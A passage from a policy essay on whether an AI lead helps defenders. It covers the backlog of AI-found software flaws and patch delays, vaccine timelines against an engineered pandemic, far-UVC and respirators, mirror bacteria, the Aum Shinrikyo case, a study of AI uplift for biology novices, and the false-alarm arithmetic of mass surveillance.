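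Organisations can also fix flaws quickly when they find them in their own code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older model two versions earlier. Companies using one of Anthropic's public models on their own code fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

Open-source software is much slower to fix because many of its maintainers are volunteers. Anthropic publishes a count of the flaws its models have found in this software. The security mailing list post *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records the figures for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for 2 November.

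| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Share fixed | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but with no known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws with a fix doubled between the two dates, but the backlog tripled because Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week and maintainers fixed about 23. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing more. Outside security firms had also confirmed about 4,100 flaws that Anthropic had apparently not yet reported, partly because it lacked the staff.

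In May Anthropic said that a serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average. That average can only include flaws that already had a fix, so it leaves out the slowest cases. Even if all 629 fixes in the later count were for flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, 61% of the flaws reported by that date would still have had no known fix more than five months later.

Some reported flaws with no recorded fix aren't dangerous. Some maintainers repair a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic may miss the repair. More than 3,000 of the reports went out without an independent check, so some are probably mistaken. Maintainers also ignore some real bugs because no attacker could easily reach them. Still, Anthropic considers the shortage of people to check and fix flaws a problem, and some maintainers have asked it to send reports more slowly.

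Anthropic's count ends when the maintainers release a fix, but a fix protects nobody until people install it. Phones and browsers mostly update themselves. A hospital may need a manufacturer's approval before it can update a scanner, a water company may be unable to stop the machine that controls its pumps to install an update, and a small firm may have nobody responsible for checking for updates. In May 2017, the WannaCry attack disrupted hospitals across England by exploiting a Windows flaw, two months after Microsoft had released a fix.

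Slow updating becomes more dangerous when AI makes attacks cheaper. Suppose a skilled criminal's time costs $20,000 per break-in and a small clinic would pay a $5,000 ransom. The clinic is safe even with poor security, because attacking it loses money. If AI cuts the cost of the break-in to $500, the clinic and thousands of others like it become profitable targets, and they can no longer safely put off updates.

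### A worked timeline

The table compares these delays with the defenders' head start. Suppose defenders get a new model on day 0 and need 30 days to find, confirm and report a flaw. The maintainers then take either two weeks or six months to write a fix. Some users install it automatically within a week. Others update once a month or once a year, and the table uses their longest possible wait. Attackers get an equally good model after 4 months (day 120) or 7 months (day 210), and from that day they can use the flaw against anyone without the fix.

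| Time to write the fix | Updates | Fix installed by | Exposed after a 4-month head start | Exposed after a 7-month head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | automatic | day 51 | 0 days | 0 days |
| 2 weeks | monthly | day 74 | 0 days | 0 days |
| 2 weeks | yearly | day 409 | 289 days | 199 days |
| 6 months | automatic | day 217 | 97 days | 7 days |
| 6 months | monthly | day 240 | 120 days | 30 days |
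| 6 months | yearly | day 575 | 455 days | 365 days |

If maintainers release fixes quickly, either head start is long enough for users who update at least monthly, but if they are slow, an extra three months of lead makes a large difference. Users who update yearly would need a head start of about 14 months even with a quick fix. That is twice the longest recent estimate, and the estimates have been getting shorter. No head start is long enough to protect machines that never receive updates.

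However, the table assumes that attackers can't use a flaw until they have a model good enough to find it, and a published fix may reveal the flaw much sooner. Anyone can compare the new code with the old to see what changed, which is far easier than searching a whole program for an unknown mistake. If attackers can do this within days using the models they already have, the yearly updater with a quick fix is exposed for a full year, from about day 44, when the fix comes out, to day 409, regardless of how long the leader's head start is.

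Anthropic follows the software industry's custom of waiting about 45 days after a flaw is fixed to publish its details. The delay gives people who update monthly time to install the fix, but a determined attacker can work out the flaw from the changed code before then. Until a fix exists, secrecy is the main protection, and it gets harder to maintain as the backlog grows, since a list of more than 4,000 unfixed flaws would be worth stealing.

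Users who are slow to install updates could therefore be worse off if the leader finds a flaw than if nobody does. The flaw in OpenBSD had apparently done no harm in 27 years. If attackers rarely find the same flaws as defenders, as Rescorla argued, many of the flaws in the backlog might have stayed hidden. But his argument was about human researchers, and many attackers will soon run models similar to the defenders' on the same public code. They will probably find many of the same flaws, so leaving the flaws alone would be safe for only a few months.

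### Would a longer lead help?

Optimists expect AI to favour the defense in the end. A company can use AI to search its own code for flaws before selling it, and one fix protects everyone who installs it, however many attackers there are. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws, the defense also has the advantage once both sides find nearly all of them. Anthropic hopes that programmes like its own will lead to "a permanent advantage for defenders". Mozilla's results show that a well-staffed developer can come close to what the optimists expect.

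If they are right, the leader needs a head start mainly to clean up old software. With new software, the developer only needs a model as good as the ones attackers have on the day of release. It would have to search the code again whenever a better model appeared, because a program that passes every test today may fail against next year's AI. The developer could stay safe without being far ahead, as long as it kept sending out fixes and its customers installed them.

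Pessimists point out that an attacker needs only one organisation that hasn't installed a fix. If 10,000 organisations use a program and 95% install a fix within a month, 500 remain open to attack, and AI can search for them with little effort. Breaking into one can also expose others, because organisations such as hospitals and banks share suppliers.

Fixing software flaws does not solve every security problem, because an attacker can also use a stolen password or a badly configured network. The models that broke into Zero Energy found routes that AISI had not deliberately created. Attackers are also already using AI. According to The Jakarta Post, separate AI-assisted attacks recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department.

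The two views mostly describe different organisations. A few months' lead probably makes a browser maker safer than it was before 2026, because its security team and automatic updates give it a favourable offense–defense balance. The same lead may do almost nothing for a clinic with ten-year-old equipment, where the balance is unfavourable. An attacker who only wants money or disruption will choose the clinic. In the model, the leader has to defend at the lowest *b* among all the organisations it wants to protect, and having good software itself doesn't raise that minimum.

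A longer lead would therefore reduce the problem but not eliminate it. It would give maintainers time to work through the backlog and protect users who install fixes a few weeks or months late. It would do much less for people who take a year to install a published fix, who would benefit more from updating sooner. If the yearly updater in the table switched to monthly updates, they would be protected 335 days sooner, which is more than the 10 months gained by extending the leader's head start from 4 months to 14.

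A leader could use more capable AI to shorten the delay itself. Many of Anthropic's partners already use Mythos Preview to write fixes, and it can help rewrite old programs in languages that prevent some common mistakes. A much better model might check each fix so thoroughly that a hospital could install it on the day it came out. It might also watch the hospital's network and stop an intruder before the fix arrived. Zero Energy did not test this because nobody was defending its network. These gains would depend more on how capable the leader's AI was than on how many months ahead it was, and attackers would eventually have similar AI.

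The leader in AI doesn't own most of the computers it wants to protect. It can't make a foreign water company install a fix, and it may break the law if it changes the company's software without permission. Governments could reduce this problem by requiring prompt updates or paying to replace old equipment. Some measures help even where a fix hasn't been installed, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login and keeping records that reveal an intruder. Anthropic and AISI both recommend such basic precautions, most of which don't require a lead in AI.

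## Defending a population against an engineered pandemic

Slow updating was the main weakness in the defense against AI-assisted hackers. Vaccines have a worse version of this problem, because a disease keeps spreading while factories make doses and nurses inject them. Suppose a weak actor has already released an engineered pathogen that passes from person to person. The leader can no longer preempt the attack and can only use its AI to limit the damage.

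*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that attackers have a strong advantage in biology. A pathogen copies itself, so a small release can grow into a worldwide disaster before anyone has a treatment, and many viruses still have no cure. The Houthis had to pay for every drone they used in the Red Sea, but an attacker with a pathogen pays only for the first few infections. The attacker's costs are the same whether the disease infects a thousand people or a billion, while the defender's costs grow with the number of people it has to protect. The balance *b* can therefore be extremely low.

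There is little evidence for this view. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a single study suggesting that offense currently has the advantage in biology, RAND's *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (2025), and adds that AI may increase that advantage. But *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs* (Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini, 2026) points out that AI can also improve detection and crisis response.

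Self-replication doesn't guarantee that the attacker wins. Health authorities stopped the SARS virus of 2002 within a year, after about 8,000 cases and without a vaccine. They isolated patients quickly, and most patients were not very infectious until they were clearly ill. An attacker would presumably look for something harder to stop, so SARS is weak reassurance, but it shows that *b* depends a lot on the disease.

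### How an outbreak outruns a vaccine

Suppose 100 people have the disease when doctors first notice it, and the number of infections doubles every 5 days. If nothing slows the spread, there are 3,200 infections after 25 days, about 100,000 after 50 days, and about 100 million after 100 days. Every 5 days that the defender saves halves the number of infections when its countermeasures arrive.

The COVID-19 vaccines were by far the fastest ever developed for a new disease. The table shows how long Moderna's vaccine took to reach each step, counting from 11 January 2020, when Chinese scientists published the virus's genome.

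| Step | Days after publication of the genome |
|---|---|
| Moderna and its government partners finish the design | 2 |
| First volunteer gets an injection | 65 |
| Final-stage trial begins | 198 |
| First results show that the vaccine works | 310 |
| United States authorises it | 342 |
| Half of Americans are fully vaccinated, with any vaccine | about 570 |

Designing the vaccine took 2 of the 342 days before authorisation, so an AI that designed it instantly would have saved only those two days. In the illustrative outbreak, saving two days would prevent about a quarter of the infections, which would spare many people but not change the outcome.

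The 100 Days Mission, an international effort, aims to make tests, treatments and vaccines available within 100 days of a new threat. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) concludes that this target is not yet achievable in many areas. Even if the target were met, the illustrative outbreak would have reached 100 million infections by then.

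The biologist Kevin Esvelt gives a real example of such rapid spread in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), a paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. Scientists in South Africa sequenced the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, and within 100 days it had infected a quarter of people in the United States and as many as half in Europe. Omicron was unusually contagious, and many people had stopped taking precautions by then. A much deadlier disease would frighten people into staying at home, which would slow it down. Still, an Omicron vaccine that arrived on day 100 would have been too late for a large share of the people it was meant to protect.

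### What AI could speed up

Earlier detection makes the rest of the response easier. If doctors notice the outbreak two weeks sooner, they face about a seventh as many infections. AI could spot unusual patterns in hospital records or in genetic sequences from sewage, but someone still has to collect the samples. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat warns that models trained on incomplete data can fail against new threats, and an engineered pathogen may not resemble anything in the training data.

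Doctors then need a test that tells them who is infected. In a 2025 review, over 90% of the people consulted named access to patient samples and reference materials as a critical obstacle to developing tests. Better AI doesn't supply laboratories with real samples, although artificial samples and computer simulations can replace some of them. Esvelt thinks fast, accurate tests could in principle control most pathogens if everyone took one every day and isolated when it was positive. He doubts that contact tracing would be enough against a disease that spreads as quickly as influenza, which people often pass on about two and a half days after catching it.

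Vaccine design is already fast for many viruses, so AI could save little time there. It could matter far more for viruses against which nobody has managed to make a vaccine, such as HIV, which still has none after four decades of research. By the earlier calculation, no lead is large enough for defense when *b* is zero, but an AI that could design a vaccine where human researchers had failed would raise *b* above zero. This may be the clearest way a very capable AI could help after a release, though only if the rest of the process were fast enough.

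Testing is harder to shorten because human bodies take time to respond. Moderna gave its volunteers two doses four weeks apart and counted infections only from two weeks after the second dose, so no volunteer could contribute to the main result for the first 42 days. In that time, a disease that doubles every 5 days grows more than 300-fold.

A leader could shorten this step by doing some of the work before an outbreak. The Secretariat describes plans for a library of prototype vaccines, each tested against one member of a viral family, that scientists could adapt to a new virus in the same family. Researchers at Oxford and the Ellison Institute are using AI to predict from people's immune responses whether a vaccine protects them, which might one day shorten the wait for infections in trials. Esvelt suggests starting early safety and efficacy trials at the same time, among the contacts of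 known patients.

The leader could also skip most of the testing and trust its AI's prediction that the vaccine is safe. If 5 billion people received the vaccine and one in 10,000 had a severe reaction that the AI failed to predict, 500,000 people would be harmed. That might be acceptable during a pandemic that would otherwise kill hundreds of millions. But a government would need great confidence in its AI to accept the risk while there were still only a few thousand cases, which is when the vaccine would do the most good.

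Making the vaccine requires factories, trained staff, and supplies such as vials. AI could help a factory produce more from the same equipment, but a leader without enough factories would have to build or convert some. Japan is setting up plants that can switch from making other medicines to making emergency vaccines, and expects them to be ready by 2028. A leader with many robot factories could do much better, provided they already existed when the outbreak began.

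Distribution may be slower still. Suppose each case would infect three others and a single dose prevents 90% of infections. A country of 340 million people would have to vaccinate at least 74% of them, or about 252 million, to stop the spread by vaccination alone. At 3 million injections a day, a little below the American peak in 2021, this would take 84 days. The disease would spread more slowly as more people got the vaccine, but many would catch it while waiting.

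Posting the vaccine to people's homes would be faster. Researchers are working on vaccines that survive without refrigeration and on patches that need no needle, and better AI might help them finish sooner. Some people would refuse any vaccine, however it was delivered. Poor countries would probably wait longest, as they did for COVID-19 vaccines. At the end of 2021, a year after the first authorisations, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

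A large lead in AI might well cut the whole process from 11 months to 100 days, and perhaps to 60 or 70 if governments accepted more risk. To cut it to 10 days, the leader would need to have the factories, the delivery system and most of the test results before the outbreak began.

### Protection that is already in place

Esvelt expects that tens of thousands of people will eventually be able to start a pandemic on their own. He proposes to delay the spread of that ability, detect new pathogens early, and prevent nearly all infections. To prevent infections, he relies mainly on equipment and buildings, since a good filter removes particles from the air whatever genes they carry. He argues that vaccines and drugs are worth having but are unreliable against someone who can look for a pathogen they don't stop.

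The defender can shrink the outbreak without preventing every infection, as long as each case infects fewer than one other person on average. The 5-day doubling time fits a disease in which each case infects three others about 8 days later, so the defender would need to block more than two-thirds of transmission. If masks, clean air or other measures block only half, each case infects 1.5 others, so the outbreak still grows, but more slowly. The table shows how blocking transmission changes the illustrative outbreak, which goes through about 12.6 rounds of infection in 100 days.

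| Transmission blocked | People each case infects | New infections per round after 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | about 100 million |
| one-third | 2 | about 630,000 |
| half | 1.5 | about 17,000 |
| 60% | 1.2 | about 1,000 |
| two-thirds | 1 | 100 |
| three-quarters | 0.75 | about 3 |

Protection that falls short of two-thirds still helps a lot, because it slows every round of transmission. Several mediocre measures can also combine to give good protection. If masks and cleaner air each block half of transmission and work independently, together they block three-quarters.

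Below the threshold, the attacker loses the advantage of self-replication. If each case infects 0.75 others on average, 100 initial cases lead to about 400 in total, so an attacker who wants a million infections would have to cause 250,000 of them directly. The same protection works against every attacker, so the leader doesn't have to divide it among them. A country that has it can be fairly safe even if others don't, because each infected traveller who arrives would cause only about three further cases before the chain died out.

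More contagious diseases require better protection. If each case infects *R* others in a population without immunity, a defender has to block more than 1 − 1/*R* of transmission for the disease to die out. For measles, *R* is about 15, so the defender has to block more than 93%.

### Masks, air and light

For the most dangerous outbreaks, Esvelt wants essential workers to have powered respirators, in which a small battery-driven pump blows filtered air into a mask. He estimates that someone sharing a small room with measles patients might be exposed to as many as 10,000 infectious units of virus. A well-fitted respirator in perfect condition would cut this to between 1 and 6. In practice, people lift their masks to adjust them and touch the outside when they take them off. He therefore wants a new design that protects untrained people, leaves most of the face visible, and is comfortable enough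 to wear all day.

In the United States, workers in food, water, power, policing, healthcare and critical manufacturing make up just over 10% of the population. Giving respirators only to these workers would barely slow the disease. If each case normally infects three others and a tenth of the population can't catch it, each case still infects about 2.7. But the protected workers could keep everyone else fed and supplied at home, which would block much of the remaining transmission. The respirators could therefore prevent a collapse of essential services, which might kill more people than the disease itself.

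Masks and isolation depend on people recognising the danger and cooperating. Esvelt proposes a phone system that would warn people when the disease was a few links away in their network of contacts, so they could take precautions before meeting anyone infected. Cleaner air works even if nobody has noticed the outbreak. Aircraft replace or filter their cabin air more than 20 times an hour when the ventilation is running, and passengers were considerably safer from COVID-19 on board than in other indoor spaces. Bringing ordinary buildings up to that standard would be expensive and often noisy.

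Germicidal light might be cheaper. Far-UVC, ultraviolet light with a wavelength between 200 and 230 nanometres, kills viruses and bacteria but does not get past the outermost layer of the skin or eye. A dose of 1 to 2 millijoules per square centimetre eliminates about 90% of the pathogens in the air. When Esvelt was writing, American guidelines allowed 478 millijoules per square centimetre of skin a day. Spread over eight hours, that is about one millijoule a minute, enough to eliminate 90% of airborne pathogens every one to two minutes.

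This might stop a virus like the original COVID-19 strain from spreading across a room, but people who talk face to face breathe each other's air within seconds. Esvelt thinks the lamps would have to deliver about one millijoule a second to protect them. Eight hours at that level would be 60 times the American limit, though the lamps would only need to be that bright while people were speaking. Another organization's international limit was about 20 times stricter, and it had declined to change that limit until researchers completed more safety studies. As with vaccines, part of the delay comes from the need to test on living bodies.

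There is also little direct evidence that these measures stop epidemics. As of 2022, nobody had tested how much far-UVC reduces transmission among people. Esvelt proposed installing lamps at many sites, switching on half of them at random, and counting infections for a year. Transmission is also hard to prevent at home, where few people will wear a respirator or install lamps. If half of all transmission happens there, perfect protection everywhere else would only reduce the number of people each case infects from 3 to 1.5. Garfinkel and Dafoe's condition that the defender must cover every avenue applies here in a weaker form, because blocking two-thirds of transmission would be enough for this disease.

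### Costs and readiness

Esvelt estimated that far-UVC lamps would cost $10,000 to $20,000 a year per 100 square metres at 2022 prices. He also cites an estimate that common infectious diseases cost the United States about $300 billion in 2017, or $2,000 per worker. If ten people work in 100 square metres, their illnesses cost about $20,000 a year. The lamps would have to prevent at least half of that loss to pay for themselves, which is unlikely because people catch so many illnesses at home. If the price fell tenfold, preventing 5% to 10% would be enough, and employers might install the lamps even if they weren't thinking about bioterrorism. Such a drop seems more plausible for far-UVC lamps, which are new and made in small numbers, than for missile interceptors, and mass production might achieve much of it without AI.

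Governments have recently cut spending on pandemic defense. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat reports that in 2025 the United States closed a group of antiviral research centres that had received about $577 million. It also ended Project NextGen, a programme for better COVID-19 vaccines. The United Kingdom, Germany and France reduced their funding for international health and research. New diagnostic tests routinely miss the 100-day target, and few antiviral drugs reach mid-stage trials. The vaccine pipeline is stronger, with the most candidates in human trials, but it depends on a handful of funders.

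Funders spent only $17 million in 2024 on tests for the priority diseases that the Secretariat tracks, excluding COVID-19. That would buy eight or nine of the interceptors that American warships fired in the Red Sea. Several parts of the system have improved, including vaccine manufacturing in Africa and early trials of vaccines for Nipah virus and Rift Valley fever. But the Secretariat is due to close in March 2027, and it has not yet settled who will track progress after that.

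AI developers and governments have also promised money for what Bengio and colleagues call societal resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm caused by AI. The largest pledge they list is $25 billion from the OpenAI Foundation for several causes, including resilience. The UK's AI Security Institute has offered grants worth up to £4 million in total. Bengio and colleagues list better indoor air, broad-spectrum antiviral drugs and early detection among the possible defenses against biological attack, but they find little evidence on how well most resilience measures would work against threats from AI.

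A leader could afford to do more than this. If far-UVC lamps cost $1,000 a year per 100 square metres, protecting a billion square metres of crowded indoor space would cost $10 billion a year, which a large country could pay today. The lack of pandemic protection is partly due to a lack of will, as was the American failure to protect every ship in the Red Sea, and a lead in AI does not automatically create that will.

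### Mirror bacteria

Masks and clean air protect people from diseases that spread between people, but some organisms might spread far beyond people. Many of life's molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but living things use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the reversed forms. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) recounts how an international group of scientists warned in *Science* in December 2024 that such bacteria might evade immune systems and cause disease in people, animals and plants.

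IFLScience's *Synthetically made mirror bacteria could pose a huge risk to multicellular life* reports that nobody had tried to build mirror bacteria when the warning about them appeared, and that the people who issued it thought the ability to do so was more than a decade away. The danger is therefore a prediction based on how ordinary bacteria and immune systems work. If the prediction is right, mirror bacteria would be much harder to defend against than a pandemic virus. They could live in soil and water and infect crops and wild animals, so indoor protection would cover only a small part of the threat.

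A leader's AI might design a drug that cured infected people, but the leader couldn't give it to every plant and animal that needed it. Scientists have considered releasing mirror versions of phages, the viruses that attack bacteria. The technical report behind the warning, quoted by Hanks in the online magazine The Debrief, concludes that these might reduce the number of mirror bacteria but would have "little realistic prospect" of preventing large and irreversible damage. *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) also reports the concern that mirror bacteria could outstrip society's ability to deploy countermeasures at scale.

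Since the warning, discussion has mostly focused on preventing anyone from creating mirror bacteria. Ecoticias, an environmental news site, reports that nearly 100 experts signed a statement in February 2025 saying that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells. Scientists who met in Paris and Manchester later in 2025 agreed that a living mirror microbe would be dangerous but disagreed about earlier stages of research. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders, which could lead to government regulation of the required technologies.

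This approach needs time, and AI could leave much less of it. If AI made the relevant research ten times as fast, a decade of work would take a year. A leader far ahead could refuse to let its own models help, but that would protect the world only until someone else's AI was good enough. The leader might search for defenses in the meantime, but on present evidence it would have to rely mainly on stopping the work before anyone succeeded.

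### Capability or time

Against a pandemic virus, a leader could use its lead to respond faster after a release or to build protection before one. In the illustrative outbreak, protection could help much more. Suppose it blocks only 60% of transmission, which isn't enough to stop the disease, and the vaccine takes 342 days to be authorised, as Moderna's did. There would be about 260,000 new infections in the last round before authorisation. Without protection, the outbreak would reach that many new infections per round on day 57, so to do as well by speed alone, the leader would have to develop its vaccine and give it to people in less than two months.

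Greater capability would still help, but mostly in the years before the attack. The leader's AI could help engineers design cheaper lamps and more comfortable respirators, and help scientists test vaccines for whole families of viruses. Robots could install the equipment and staff reserve factories. All of this would make defense cheaper. If the leader blocked more than two-thirds of transmission this way, its lead would have changed the offense–defense balance rather than overcome it, much as cheap interceptors could in the nuclear case. Other countries could then buy the same lamps and be nearly as safe without an AI lead.

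A leader may have little time to prepare its defences. Bengio and colleagues report that the best closed AI models were less than a year ahead of the best open ones on general benchmarks in early 2026. Many specialised tools for biological design are already openly available. One study they cite found a high potential for misuse in 23% of the best-performing tools, and more than 60% of those were fully open source. Refitting a country's public buildings would probably take years. A leader that waited to start until its own AI could design a dangerous pathogen would not finish in time, unless its robots could build far faster than today's construction firms.

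Governments don't need an AI lead to begin installing the most useful protection, because they could do so with existing technology. A lead of several years would help a government that spent those years building this protection, but it would do little for one that kept an excellent vaccine-designing AI in reserve and waited for an outbreak. Even a government that had built the protection would be largely unprotected against mirror bacteria, and its safety would depend on finding the people trying to make the bacteria.

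## Finding a small group before it attacks

A group trying to make a mirror bacterium or a pandemic virus might have fewer than a dozen members. Any government has enough police to arrest them, but it must first identify them. Vaccines and masks may fail or arrive too late, so an AI leader can rely on its lead for safety only if it can find such groups before they release anything. The best-documented test of this is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that spent about five years trying to kill large numbers of people.

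### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum began as a yoga school in Tokyo in the 1980s. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan and $1 billion in assets. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011) reconstructs its weapons programmes with the help of former leaders, some of whom were on death row. *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* (Bleek) summarises those findings and describes the cult's biological programme as the most extensive known outside a government. The programme's head had done doctoral work in virology, another senior member was a doctor, and the cult spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. According to a profile on the Federation of American Scientists website, its chief chemist reportedly joined because the cult had better laboratories than his university.

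In 1990 the cult tried to make botulinum toxin, a bacterial poison, and sprayed the product from trucks near Japan's parliament, an airport and two American naval bases, but nobody fell ill. It tried again with anthrax in 1993 and harmed no people, not even members who accidentally inhaled the material. Bleek thinks the cult probably never had a dangerous strain of either organism, and that it would have failed at a later step even if it had. Its head of biology knew viruses, not bacteria. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes Danzig saying that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas trained people can make chemical weapons by following a recipe.

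The cult had more success with sarin, a nerve agent. It released sarin in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994 and on five Tokyo subway trains on 20 March 1995. The two attacks killed 20 people, most of them in Tokyo, where about 5,500 more were injured. Chemical weapons experts told US Senate staff that tens of thousands could have died on the subway if the cult had made fewer mistakes.

The police had many warnings. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) lists complaints from 1989 onwards that the cult was kidnapping and beating recruits. That year a lawyer acting against the cult disappeared with his wife and baby son. Cult members had murdered all three. In 1993, during the anthrax attempt, neighbours complained of a stench from a cult building in Tokyo. Police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the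 subway attack. In April 1994, two months before Matsumoto, a group of lawyers representing victims told police that the cult's leader was preaching about sarin. Hirata, who belonged to the group, records a further report that September (Hirata 2001). In July 1994 a strong smell spread from the cult's main compound, and police left when members refused to let them in. Kyle Olson, an outside analyst, wrote in January 1995 that terrorists had used Matsumoto as a rehearsal and would attack the Tokyo subway next.

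Within six months of Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, the police had raided about 300 places and arrested 398 people. They had the strength to do this before the attack, and the Japanese government could outspend the cult hundreds of times over. That lead didn't stop the cult's chemical weapons programme. Its biological programme failed because the cult lacked the skill, even though it had the money.

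Even clumsy policing sometimes helped. In 1990 the police arrested three leaders for fraud over a land purchase, without knowing that the cult was building a chemical weapons plant on the land. Expecting a raid, the cult dismantled its chemical and biological facilities, and it did not return to biological weapons until 1992. But in 1995, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the leaders learned that a raid was coming and planned the subway attack to disrupt the investigation. By then they had sarin, whereas in 1990 they had no working weapon. Preemption is therefore safest early in a plot, but that is also when the evidence is weakest.

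### Does AI lower the skill barrier?

A cult like Aum could now ask an AI model for the expertise Aum lacked. How well the model does in a biology exam doesn't show whether its answers would help someone at a laboratory bench. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience.

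The researchers randomly assigned half of the participants to use only the internet and the other half to use the internet plus the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They produced a harmless virus, and nobody taught them the methods.

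Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (69% against 55%) and got further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which runs from a moderate hindrance to a substantial boost. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group would finish, more than did, which is a good reason to distrust confident guesses on this subject, including reassuring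 ones.

The newest model that participants in the trial could use came out in August 2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, since newer tools make fewer errors and people are getting better at using them. But a real attack would be harder than the trial, because the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to join the steps into one project. The result is also weak evidence about people with some training, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask better questions. Aum's virologist had such training, and AI might have helped him far more than it helped the novices.

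AI could also increase the danger by persuading more people to attempt an attack, even if it made no one more skilled. If 1,000 people try to start a pandemic and each has a one-in-100,000 chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1%. Multiplying each person's chance by 2.62, the top of the interval, raises the total to 2.6%. If AI also leads ten times as many people to try, it rises to about 23%. A trial that pays volunteers to take part can't measure how many more people AI would persuade.

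Groups may also need fewer members if AI can do some of the work. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* suggests cults may be especially bad at such projects, because a paranoid and fantasy-prone atmosphere spoils scientific judgement. Two or three people with a competent AI adviser might avoid that problem. They would also lack most of what drew police attention to Aum, such as kidnapped recruits, angry neighbours and fraudulent land deals.

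### Bostrom's argument for preventive policing

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom examines the extreme version of this danger. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black one would be a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Physicists could not have kept the method secret for long, and governments could not have removed all the world's glass and metal.

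He calls this a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that civilisation will very probably be devastated unless society changes. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of humanity, or a fall in world economic output of more than half that lasts over a decade. The less damage each use does, the easier the technology must be to use to qualify. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities might survive. But a single group of five would be enough to devastate civilisation if it could make a pathogen that kills billions after one release.

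The argument depends on what Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He thinks they plausibly make up more than one in a million people, or over 8,000 worldwide. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an EA Forum essay, objects that not many people want to cause a global catastrophe. That is surely true, and most of those who do will never try. But for the worst technologies even a few such people are too many, and Bostrom estimates that halving the residual would reduce Type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%.

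Threats of punishment don't deter people who are willing to die, so Bostrom concludes that states would need to intercept almost every attempt. To show how they might do it, he imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. If the system cost about $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1% of world economic output. Bostrom doesn't claim it would cost this little today, but cameras and computing keep getting cheaper.

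So a leader could probably afford to watch everyone. Whether it could pick out the right people is less clear.

### Eight hundred thousand false alarms

Even a very accurate system raises many false alarms when it looks for something very rare. If it wrongly flags only 0.01% of innocent people, then in a world of 8 billion it flags 800,000 of them. Suppose 100 people are preparing a mass-casualty attack and the system flags 99. About one in 8,000 of the people flagged is a plotter. Better AI might cut the error rate tenfold, but the system would still flag 80,000 innocent people. To flag no more innocent people than plotters, it could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 80 million.

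But the alarm only starts an investigation. The table adds two more checks, each of which clears 99% of the remaining innocent people but also 5% of the plotters.

| Stage | Innocent people still under suspicion | Plotters still under suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic screening of everyone | 800,000 | 99 |
| Closer check by a better AI | 8,000 | 94 |
| Police investigation | 80 | 89 |

Follow-up can therefore make the number of false alarms manageable. If the police investigated all 800,000 themselves, at ten hours each, they would need about 4,400 full-time investigators. Many large cities employ more police officers than that. But this assumes that the system judges each person once a year. If it judged everyone again every day with the same error rate, the police would need about 1.6 million investigators.

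The checks also have to make different mistakes. A microbiologist who works odd hours and orders unusual supplies may look suspicious to both AIs for the same reasons. After the Matsumoto attack, suspicion fell first on a local man who had chemicals at home, although it turned out that he could not have made sarin from them.

Missed plotters are a worse problem than false alarms. The three stages in the table miss 11 of the 100 plotters. If each of the 11 has a one-in-ten chance of starting a pandemic, there is a 69% chance that at least one succeeds. To bring that chance below about 1%, the leader would have to catch 99.9% of plotters. Each extra check that protects innocent people risks clearing another plotter, so the leader must either accept more false alarms or use much better evidence.

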